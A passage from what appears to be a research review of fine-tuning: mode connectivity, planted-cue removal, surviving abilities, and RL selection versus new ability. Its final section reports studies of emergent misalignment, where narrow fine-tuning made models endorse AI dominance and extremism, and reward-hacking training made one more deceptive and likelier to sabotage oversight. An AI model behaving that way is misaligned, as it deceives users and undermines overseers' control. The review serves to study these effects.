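| QQP | Ordinary questions, F1 | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| QQP | Questions with reordered words, F1 | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| CoLA | Ordinary sentences, correlation with the right answers | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other sources, correlation with the right answers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

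The split is clearest on MNLI, where the groups differ by half a point on ordinary sentences and by 20 points on HANS. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as sensitive to syntax and the smaller one as ignoring word order. But even the larger group scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on these HANS pairs, so it usually followed the shortcut.

Another part of HANS complicates this description. It contains pairs such as "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked", where the second sentence is a complete clause of the first but doesn't follow from it. Models in the smaller group tended to do better on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that these models had not learned enough syntax to be misled by it. But every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a model that relied only on word overlap would have been misled too.

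The other two tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the groups differ by only 1.2 points on the reordered questions and separate more cleanly on ordinary questions, so the basins may reflect how well each model learned the task rather than how it generalises. On CoLA, the smaller group contains only one model, which happened to generalise best.

### What else could explain the groups

Flat regions of the loss are often said to produce models that generalise better, so Juneja and colleagues also measured sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a small distance of each MNLI model. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than the model's position relative to the two groups did. Position was itself a weaker predictor when they measured it with the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap. With the full set of 512 test sentences, its correlation with HANS accuracy was −0.49 using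 the barrier and stronger than −0.65 using the gap.

Straight-line distance between the models' weights predicted HANS accuracy about as well as the gap did. The groups could therefore be an effect of distance, like the barriers in the ring-shaped loss. Juneja and colleagues consider almost exactly this possibility and reply that distance rises more steeply with the gap for pairs in the same group than for pairs in different groups, whereas a single symmetrical ring would give the same relationship for every pair. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but more complicated versions remain possible.

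If the groups are separate basins, fine-tuning should rarely move a model from one to the other. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through fine-tuning and found that those near the boundary of the weaker group could drift into the stronger one, while models near the centre of either group moved closer to its centre. This suggests that one could often tell early in a run which group a model will end up in. However, the runs made only three passes over the data, so they don't show that a central model would stay in its group however long it trained.

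### Limits on the shared-start rule

Neyshabur and colleagues found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share a basin, but the BERT results show that this is not a general rule. Differences in neuron order can't easily explain the exception, because when Juneja and colleagues tried to match the neurons within each attention head, the best match left them in their original order.

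The new output layer may be part of the cause. Its random starting values differ from run to run, so the first gradients push the pretrained weights in different directions. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the gaps shrank and the strong grouping disappeared. A language model fine-tuned to write answers usually keeps its pretrained output layer, which removes this source of divergence.

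Juneja and colleagues also found no clear groups among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but had longer pretraining. They suggest that more pretraining might remove the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the effect of pretraining length more directly. They made two copies of a network, added a small perturbation to the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order, so any barrier between the two at the end must come from the perturbation.

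Changing a single weight in an image network near its random starting point was enough to produce a barrier. Pretrained networks were far more stable, and more pretraining made small image models more stable still. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps of pretraining, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE. The same sometimes happened with OLMo, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. They suspect that very long pretraining can make a model brittle, but did not test this explanation.

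Kwok and colleagues also found little or no correlation between barriers and distance in their fine-tuned language models, but a close relationship in their image models. This makes it less likely that barriers between BERT models are due only to distance, although Kwok and colleagues used different tasks and a different source of variation from Juneja and colleagues.

### Mechanisms as responses to changed inputs

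HANS tests one family of shortcuts in one language task. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, proposed a general definition of what it means for two models to use the same mechanism. It starts from a list of possible changes to the input, each of which alters one attribute and leaves the others alone. Replacing the background of a photograph while keeping the object is one such change. A model with weights θ is invariant to a change if

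L(θ; original data) = average of L(θ; changed data)

where the average covers the different values the attribute could take. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same changes on the list.

Researchers can test whether two models meet this definition without understanding their internal workings, but for the same reason it covers only part of what "mechanism" usually means. Two programs that multiply numbers by different methods would count as similar, because they respond identically to every change of input. The definition also ignores how strongly a model relies on a feature. A model that relies slightly on the background and one that relies on it alone both fail to be invariant to it, so they would count as similar if they agreed on the rest of the list.

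To create clearly dissimilar models, Lubana and colleagues added cues to image datasets. In one version of CIFAR-10, they added a 3×3-pixel box whose position depended on the picture's class. The box is much easier to learn than the shape of a ship or a frog, so networks trained on these images relied on it. They compared these networks with others trained on the same pictures without boxes, using test images in which they had removed the box, moved it at random, or kept it and swapped the picture behind it.

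For two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with boxes and one without, they found a curved path with no barrier:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two trained networks, and training adjusts only the weights θ_M, which bend the path. The loss stayed low along the path on the kind of images used to find it, but networks at different points responded differently to moved boxes and swapped pictures, so the mechanism changed along the path. Juneja and colleagues found similar curves between BERT models from the two MNLI groups.

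Curved paths like these should be expected. Lubana and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, if a network has slightly more neurons per layer than it needs, any two perfect solutions are joined by a continuous path of zero loss, whatever features they rely on. Ordinary mode connectivity therefore can't be used to tell whether two models share a mechanism.

The straight line between the two networks had a barrier. The barrier remained after Lubana and colleagues reordered one network's neurons so that their activity matched the other network's as closely as possible.

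### Fine-tuning away a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues next fine-tuned networks that had learned to rely on the box, using images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks on images with boxes, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box whenever there was one. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box, but a rate that large can also destroy much of what the network learned in pretraining.

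The one exception was when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training data. In that case, even a small learning rate led to a barrier and a change of mechanism. The network had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so it had to learn new features to do the task without boxes.

These results suggested a way to remove the cue deliberately, which Lubana and colleagues call connectivity-based fine-tuning. It needs a small set of clean images without the cue, along with images that have it. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

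- The ordinary classification loss on the clean images.
- A barrier term, |1 − L(θ_mix)|, where θ_mix is a random mixture of the current and original networks, usually near the midpoint, and L is its loss on images with the cue. This term pushes the loss of the mixtures up to 1, which puts a barrier between the two networks.
- An invariance term, which compares the network's average internal representation of each class with and without the cue, and penalises the squared difference.

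The barrier term moves the network away from its old solution, and the invariance term steers it towards one that ignores the cue. The table gives accuracies for networks trained with the cue in 60% of images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour and position of the box together identify the class.

| Dataset and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, swapped picture |
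|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, last layer retrained | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, without the barrier term | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, without the invariance term | 73.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
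| CIFAR-100, connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, without the barrier term | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% | 81.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time when the picture was swapped. A standard test would not have shown this reliance on the box, because the network scored 75.7% on clean images. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced the 83.4% to 8.8%, about the 10% expected by chance, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. A new network trained on the same 2,500 images reached only 47.5%, so the method kept much of the benefit of the original training.

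The method was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original images had cues, the fine-tuned network still followed the box 46% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The comparison with the other methods is also somewhat uneven, because they fine-tuned only on clean images, while connectivity-based fine-tuning could compare images with and without the cue.

On CIFAR-10, training with either term alone removed most of the network's reliance on the box. On CIFAR-100, the invariance term did very little without the barrier term. But a barrier doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. In another dataset, each CIFAR-10 picture appeared beside an item of clothing that indicated its class. With the barrier term but no invariance term, the network scored 74.2% without this cue and only 40.4% with the correct one. It still relied on the cue, but had learned to treat it as evidence against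 the right answer.

### Two claims about barriers

Two different claims connect barriers to mechanisms:

- If a barrier remains between two models after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they use different mechanisms.
- If there is no barrier between two models, they use the same mechanism.

The first claim doesn't imply the second. The first would still be true if many pairs of models with different mechanisms had no barrier between them, but a single such pair would make the second false.

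The argument that fine-tuning is shallow because models stay connected needs the second claim, that connected models share a mechanism. It also needs ordinary fine-tuning to leave a model linearly connected to the pretrained one, which is often true but depends on the learning rate, the task and the model. Together, these premises imply that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the mechanism unchanged. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier abstract of Lubana and colleagues' work, makes this argument explicitly. Their 2023 paper conjectures only the first claim and allows for exceptions to the second. Its conclusion about planted cues doesn't depend on either claim, because Lubana and colleagues tested directly whether the fine-tuned networks still followed the box.

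The paper also contains a proof, which it presents as support for the conjecture. The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is

f(x) = (1/N) Σ max(0, wᵢ · x)

Along the straight line between two such networks, both with zero loss, each neuron's output for a given input either changes linearly or bends upwards where the neuron switches on or off. If there is no barrier, the total output must stay constant along the line. A sum of outputs that can only bend upwards is constant only if none of them bends, so each neuron must be switched on for the same inputs in both networks. Lubana and colleagues then argue that two networks relying on features of different complexity can't match in this way, however one orders their neurons.

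This shows a limited version of the second claim, that certain different mechanisms lead to a barrier, but it does not show the first. The result is also hard to extend to ordinary networks, because the proof has every neuron add to the output with the same positive weight. In ordinary networks, output weights can be positive or negative, so an upward bend in one neuron's contribution can cancel a downward bend in another's.

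### Counterexamples

Lubana and colleagues themselves point out that the second claim fails for linear models. For example, the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on data in which x₁ and x₂ both always equal the right answer y. The weights (1, 0) give a perfect model that uses only x₁, and (0, 1) gives one that uses only x₂. Any mixture of the two, with weights (1 − λ, λ), outputs (1 − λ)y + λy = y, so there is no barrier between them. But replacing x₁ with random numbers ruins the first model and leaves the second unaffected.

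Lubana and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because training tends to make a network use all equally simple features at once. In the example, gradient descent starting from zero would end at (½, ½). But fine-tuning doesn't start from zero. A model that had learned the weights (1, 0) on earlier data, where only x₁ was informative, would already have zero loss on the new data, so gradient descent would not change its weights.

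A counterexample among ordinary networks would be two networks with no barrier between them on shared data, only one of which fails when a particular feature of the input changes. The BERT results come close, but they are not a strict counterexample because differences of degree don't count under Lubana and colleagues' definition. In the larger MNLI group, HANS accuracy averaged 30.1% with a standard deviation of 11 points, so models in the same basin differed considerably in how much they relied on word overlap.

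Other evidence concerns what connected models predict. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, split training runs into many copies and trained each copy on the data in a different order. If the split came late enough, mixtures of the finished copies nearly always had lower loss than the copies. But where the copies had not fitted their training data perfectly, the share of examples that all of them got right was much smaller than their average accuracy. Yunis concludes that connection is only loosely related to similarity of function. However, this measure exaggerates the differences, because adding copies can only shrink the set of examples that all of them get right. If ten models were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, all ten would be right on only about 35% of examples.

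The first claim also has possible exceptions. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between RoBERTa models about as high as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not form clear groups with different strategies. They may still differ in ways that HANS does not test, since it covers only a few shortcuts. It is also hard to be sure that a study has accounted for every symmetry. Lubana and colleagues matched only neuron order, but Theus and colleagues lowered barriers between transformers by using rotations as well.

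Even networks with no exact symmetries can have a similar problem. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks in which fixed weights make every neuron structurally different. The inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions, so a neuron that has no access to one input may recover the same information from others that vary with it. Neurons can therefore exchange roles from one run to the next, and a barrier between two such networks might reflect only a difference in which neurons fill which roles.

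### Feature connectivity and larger models

A stricter test looks at every layer instead of only the final loss. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) defines two models as layerwise linearly feature connected if, on each input,

h(θ(λ)) is proportional to (1 − λ)h(θ_A) + λh(θ_B)

at every layer, where h is the list of numbers the layer outputs. In other words, mixing the weights has nearly the same effect as mixing the internal features. The property regularly appeared together with linear mode connectivity, and if two models have equal loss, it implies linear mode connectivity.

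Passing this test is strong evidence that two models are compatible, but not that they share a mechanism. For example, the linear models (1, 0) and (0, 1) pass perfectly. The features of θ_A and θ_B can differ considerably, because the test requires only that they mix smoothly. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends the idea to models fine-tuned from the same starting point on different tasks, which have learned to do different things.

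*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) also found smooth paths between large language models that behave differently. It mixes an instruction-tuned model, which answers directly, with a "thinking" model trained to reason at length. As the share of the thinking model rose, the mixtures reasoned more, and their internal representations changed gradually. The main direction of that change correlated with the mixing proportion at 0.974. The paper concludes that both models lie in the same basin. If so, models in the same basin can behave very differently.

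*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Loss and accuracy changed smoothly along the line between a student of a pretrained model and a student of a post-trained one. This does not rule out a barrier, since a loss can rise and fall smoothly.

Neither result shows whether the two ends of the line use different mechanisms or the same mechanism to different degrees. A thinking model may carry out the same steps as the instruction-tuned model but write more of them down. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could adapt the planted-cue test. They would teach two copies of a language model to use different clues to the answer, then fine-tune both on problems where the two clues are equally reliable. If there were no barrier between the copies but each failed only when its own clue was misleading, the second claim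 would be false for language models too.

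## Whether old abilities survive under new behaviour

Image classifiers can keep relying on a planted cue even after fine-tuning on images that lack it. Jain and colleagues asked whether useful abilities also survive in a language model that no longer shows them after fine-tuning. They chose tasks simple enough that they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning and could measure what remained afterwards.

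### A model that counts letters

The main experiments used transformers with about three million weights. A set of grammar rules generated long strings of the letters a, b and c, and markers in front of each string specified a task and a letter. One task was to count how often the letter appeared in the last 40 positions, and another was to find where it appeared for the sixth time. The models learned five such tasks in up to 200,000 training steps.

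Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on one task, counting b. They varied how often the models had been asked to count b during pretraining, from 0.1% to 30% of the time. They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making b appear exactly one more time than a. A model that could already count a could then get the right answer by adding one.

Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining relied on the shortcut. When every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut, one such model's accuracy at counting b was 100% on new strings with it and 0% on strings without it. The model's accuracy at counting a fell from 100% before fine-tuning to 17.5% on strings without the shortcut and 0% on strings with it. Judging by its answers, the model had lost the ability to count a.

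The old ability could seem to disappear even without a shortcut. A model that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned to count b, but its accuracy at counting a fell to 10.2%. A model that had often counted b in pretraining kept 97.5% accuracy at counting a.

### Wrappers

Jain and colleagues count an ability as present if a linear readout can extract the right answer from the model's internal state at some layer, whether or not the model outputs it. If the old ability computes f(x), fine-tuning may leave f in place and add a small function g, which they call a wrapper, so that the model outputs g(f(x)). In the shortcut experiment, f counts the a's and g adds one to the count.

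To find the wrapper, they estimated how much removing each row of each weight matrix would help the model count a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 rows made the model good at counting a again and worse at counting b. Like grafting's mask search, this search could have supplied some of the ability. But choosing 15 of the model's roughly 10,000 rows takes only about 160 bits, which is very little information to build a counting procedure from.

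They also trained linear probes, single layers that predict the count of a from the model's internal state after each block. The probes usually did about as well on fine-tuned models as on the original. Their accuracy dropped only when a model had rarely counted b in pretraining and the fine-tuning used a higher learning rate.

Another experiment recovered the ability without changing the fine-tuned model's weights. In pretraining, the model saw three markers that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter, and the other two only with *a*. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model to count *b* using the general marker. It then failed to count *a* with that marker, but counted it perfectly with either of the others, provided it had often counted *b* in pretraining.

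The results were similar in transformers that Jain and colleagues had compiled from a written program, using a library called Tracr. In one of these, removing a single weight restored much of the ability to count occurrences of "a". But fine-tuning at a very high learning rate disrupted the compiled models' original procedure, and gentle retraining could not restore it.

The wrapper was clearest when the data contained the shortcut, which made the new answer a trivial change to an old one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning will reuse an old ability when that is enough to lower the loss, but weaker evidence about tasks that no old ability comes close to solving.

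### Retraining the old ability

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had often counted b in pretraining did well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted b took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b instead of a needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy.

In the hardest case, the fine-tuned model needed only about a third fewer steps than the control. The step counts understate the difference, because the control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates, while the fine-tuned models recovered even at the lower one. However, the fine-tuned models were pretrained on five tasks and the control seems to have been trained on only one, so some of their advantage may have come from the broader training.

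The researchers also tried to remove the ability by training models to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Retraining reversed this training about as quickly as it reversed ordinary fine-tuning.

### Stories without twists

In a second set of experiments, models with 91 million weights wrote short children's stories. Prompts from the TinyStories-Instruct dataset could ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had one. Their control was pretrained in the same way, but without any twist stories.

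The most useful comparison is with the models that learned to ignore requests for a twist, because they started retraining at the same level as the control. A separate language model judged whether each story had a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to ignore requests for twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
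| Fine-tuned to ignore requests for twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control with no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps. The percentages are also imprecise, since nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on as few as 16 stories. The loss on twist stories is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control. Probes for twists also lost little accuracy after fine-tuning.

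These models are tiny by current standards, and each learned a narrow range of material. A large language model has many more abilities that could partly replace one another, and its developers may fine-tune it in several stages on varied data. The experiments show that an ability can survive even when a model's answers suggest it has gone, but they can't show how often this happens in large models.

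### When quick relearning is evidence

An ability may return quickly even if fine-tuning destroyed it. The retraining data may teach it from scratch, particularly if the task is easy. Related knowledge can also speed up learning, just as someone who has forgotten all their Spanish but still knows Italian would relearn it faster than most people could learn it.

A good control for both explanations is a model that has the same related knowledge, starts from the same score and goes through the same retraining, but never had the ability. Any help from the data or related knowledge will also benefit the control, so if the fine-tuned model still learns faster than the control, some part of the old ability probably remained. The twist experiment comes close to this design.

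For a large language model, this control would mean repeating pretraining without the ability, which is rarely affordable. With factual knowledge, researchers can instead retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. Suppose developers have tried to make a model unlearn a thousand unrelated facts. If retraining on half of them brings back the other half, the second half must have survived in the weights, because the retraining data can't have taught the model those facts.

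The same reasoning applies when unrelated training revives a behaviour. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's safety training even when users did not intend this. If harmless data is enough to bring back harmful answers, the model must already have been able to write them.

### Existing circuits in larger models

Studies of larger models look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task largely by itself, and compare it before and after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and ends with a question about one of them. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions,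 replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit kept at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. But arithmetic training had raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads account for only six or seven of them. The arithmetic models' own circuits were much larger, with 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

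The added heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones. Some passed on the position of the right box's contents in the prompt, and others used that position to fetch the object's name. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. The gain may come from changes earlier in the network, as with any copied activations. But the test shows that Llama-7B could use the fine-tuned model's signals, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had replaced the mechanism.

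Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead studied arithmetic tasks that the pretrained models did badly, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They defined a circuit as the 5% of connections between components that most affected the output. In the three tasks they compared most closely, the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the connections into a new circuit.

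This suggests that preservation depends on how much of the task a model can already do. But the evidence for a new circuit is indirect. A small change in score can move a connection into or out of the top 5%, and new connections between old components could carry out a new procedure or improve an old one.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave a signal that is active even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their internal states over the first five tokens.

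The average difference revealed what the training was about. When the researchers added a scaled-up copy of it to a model's internal state, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even though the second agent had ten times as many questions.

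Minder and colleagues then removed the signal by resetting the internal state to its original value along that one direction. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so part of the damage to their older abilities came from the signal rather than from deletion. In the third, it rose slightly, but about as much as when the researchers reset other directions.

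They attribute the signal to overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in ordinary text weakened the signal, though it sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Narrowly fine-tuned models, including the letter-counting ones, may therefore be poor guides to the training of a general assistant.

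### Does reinforcement learning select or create?

Researchers disagree about whether RL only makes a model more reliable at choosing good solutions from among those it could already produce, or whether long enough training gives it new abilities. As with TinyLoRA, the size of the update alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, argue for selection. They studied four pairs of models, each a base model and an RL-trained version of it. They checked which token the RL-trained version would have preferred at each position in the base model's answers to mathematics problems. The two models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. At nearly all of these, the RL model's choice was among the base model's five most likely tokens. The paper's text reports no exceptions, but its table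 shows them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

In their next test, they had the base model write an answer and substituted the RL model's choice of token wherever the two disagreed. This had to reproduce the RL model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement makes the base model write the RL model's answer. The test does show how few corrections this takes.

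Akgül and colleagues also trained a rank-32 LoRA update to imitate each RL model's token probabilities, using the RL model's own answers to just 100 problems. The updates had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models, yet they matched the RL models on two mathematics benchmarks. For the smallest model, accuracy was 23.3% before RL, 49.2% after it and 49.5% with the LoRA update. The updates were trained to copy models that RL had already improved, so the result shows only how compactly the changes from RL can be stored.

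Their training method, ReasonMaxxer, gives better evidence because it needs no RL-trained teacher. It samples 20 answers per problem from the base model and keeps 50 problems that the model gets right only some of the time. It then raises the probability of choices that led to right answers and lowers it for choices that led to wrong ones, but only where the model is uncertain. On six mathematics tests, this raised a seven-billion-weight Qwen model's average from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two published RL runs reached 41.0% and 48.5%. The method closely resembles a single round of RL on stored answers, so it shows that these gains don't require a long run, but not what a long run might add.

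### The trouble with counting attempts

Researchers often test for selection by letting the base model try many times. If its chance of success is p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a model, when it always chose its most likely token, solved only after RL. With 64 randomly sampled attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result.

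For harder problems, the answer depends on k, the number of attempts. A success rate of one in a thousand per attempt gives a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 98% chance in 4,000. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write almost any solution, because it gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability. A claim that RL only selects therefore needs to specify a limit on the number of attempts.

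Training that seems only to select among a model's existing choices at each token can also produce a new ability. Suppose a solution depends on 30 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a billion attempts, too rarely to be of practical use. If training raises the success rate of each choice to 98%, the model will solve the problem 55% of the time.

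### Evidence from longer training

Du and colleagues also compared short and long RL runs on a 1.5-billion-weight model. A short run raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Much of this gain was in presentation, since strengthening a few internal features in the original model, mostly ones linked to layout and the start of new steps, raised the share to 19.2%. A further 2,000 steps of RL then raised accuracy, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. That gain is harder to attribute to presentation, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems before.

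The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the base model almost always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs for families of simulation problems it had rarely solved before RL. It could then combine skills it had learned separately and solve harder variants, though the gains on these variants shrank as difficulty rose. It still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

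*OMEGA* (2025) reports a less favourable result in mathematics. RL greatly improved individual skills, often to above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the difference to the tasks. Combining two simulations can mean joining two pieces of code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new line of reasoning.

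Artificial tasks make it easier to control what a model has learned beforehand. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models to apply several text operations one after another. RL after supervised training substantially improved accuracy on combinations of various lengths.

Whether RL works can depend on what the model can already do. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the task was to apply four operations, such as rotating a string or changing its case. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. When supervised training on combinations came first, it brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of operations, accuracy rose from about 48% to 61%. RL needed some correct attempts to strengthen, and here the model had to learn to produce them through supervised training.

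## How a small weight update can change behaviour widely

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) showed in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that a low-rank update can change a model's answers on almost every subject, while retraining every weight of the same model can leave most of its answers unchanged. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, on thousands of flawed answers. One dataset consisted of code with security holes, and another of harmful medical advice.

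They then asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and collected 800 answers from each model. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| | Bad behaviour stayed narrow | Bad behaviour spread |
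|---|---|---|
| Low-rank update (LoRA, rank 32) | Insecure code, presented as a requested exercise: 0.0% | Insecure code: 4.75% |
| Full fine-tuning | Insecure code: 0.12% | Harmful medical advice: 22.1% |

The LoRA updates are small only in rank, 32 in a model whose internal state has 5,120 dimensions.

The top left case is the least clear of the four. Drake and Eberstadt added a note to the training prompts saying that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate security exercise, a technique called inoculation prompting. This stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but the model also learned less of the narrow behaviour. Insecure code made up 9.7% of its coherent code answers, compared with 27.8% without the note.

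### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) that models trained this way can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

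Drake and Eberstadt report that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time in GPT-4o, 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% in a version of Qwen2.5-32B specialised for code, excluding incoherent answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all answers.

Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the insecure code with harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and produced the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also produced it with a rank-one LoRA update to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-one update on insecure code, 10.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, about twice the share at rank 32, though they ran the rank-one experiment only once.

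Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

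Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a second model to reward bad answers, and again the bad behaviour spread. A reward carries so little information that they suggest general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Most of these datasets are artificial, and the effect was weaker with more realistic training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on flawed answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent.

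### How a rank-one update could do this

A rank-one update adds a fixed vector u to a layer's output, in proportion to how much of a pattern v the input contains. If only requests for code contain much of v, the update changes only answers about code. If nearly every input contains about the same amount of v, the update adds nearly the same vector to the model's internal state each time.

Suppose that u also points in a direction the model already uses to represent a malicious speaker. Later layers learned in pretraining how such a speaker talks about money, politics or marriage, so they can turn this one addition into bad answers on all those subjects. The update doesn't need to contain any of that knowledge. Both updates have rank one, so you can't tell from their rank how widely they change behaviour. A short move through weight space can also affect behaviour more than a much longer one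 in a random direction, because later layers already respond to the direction it adds.

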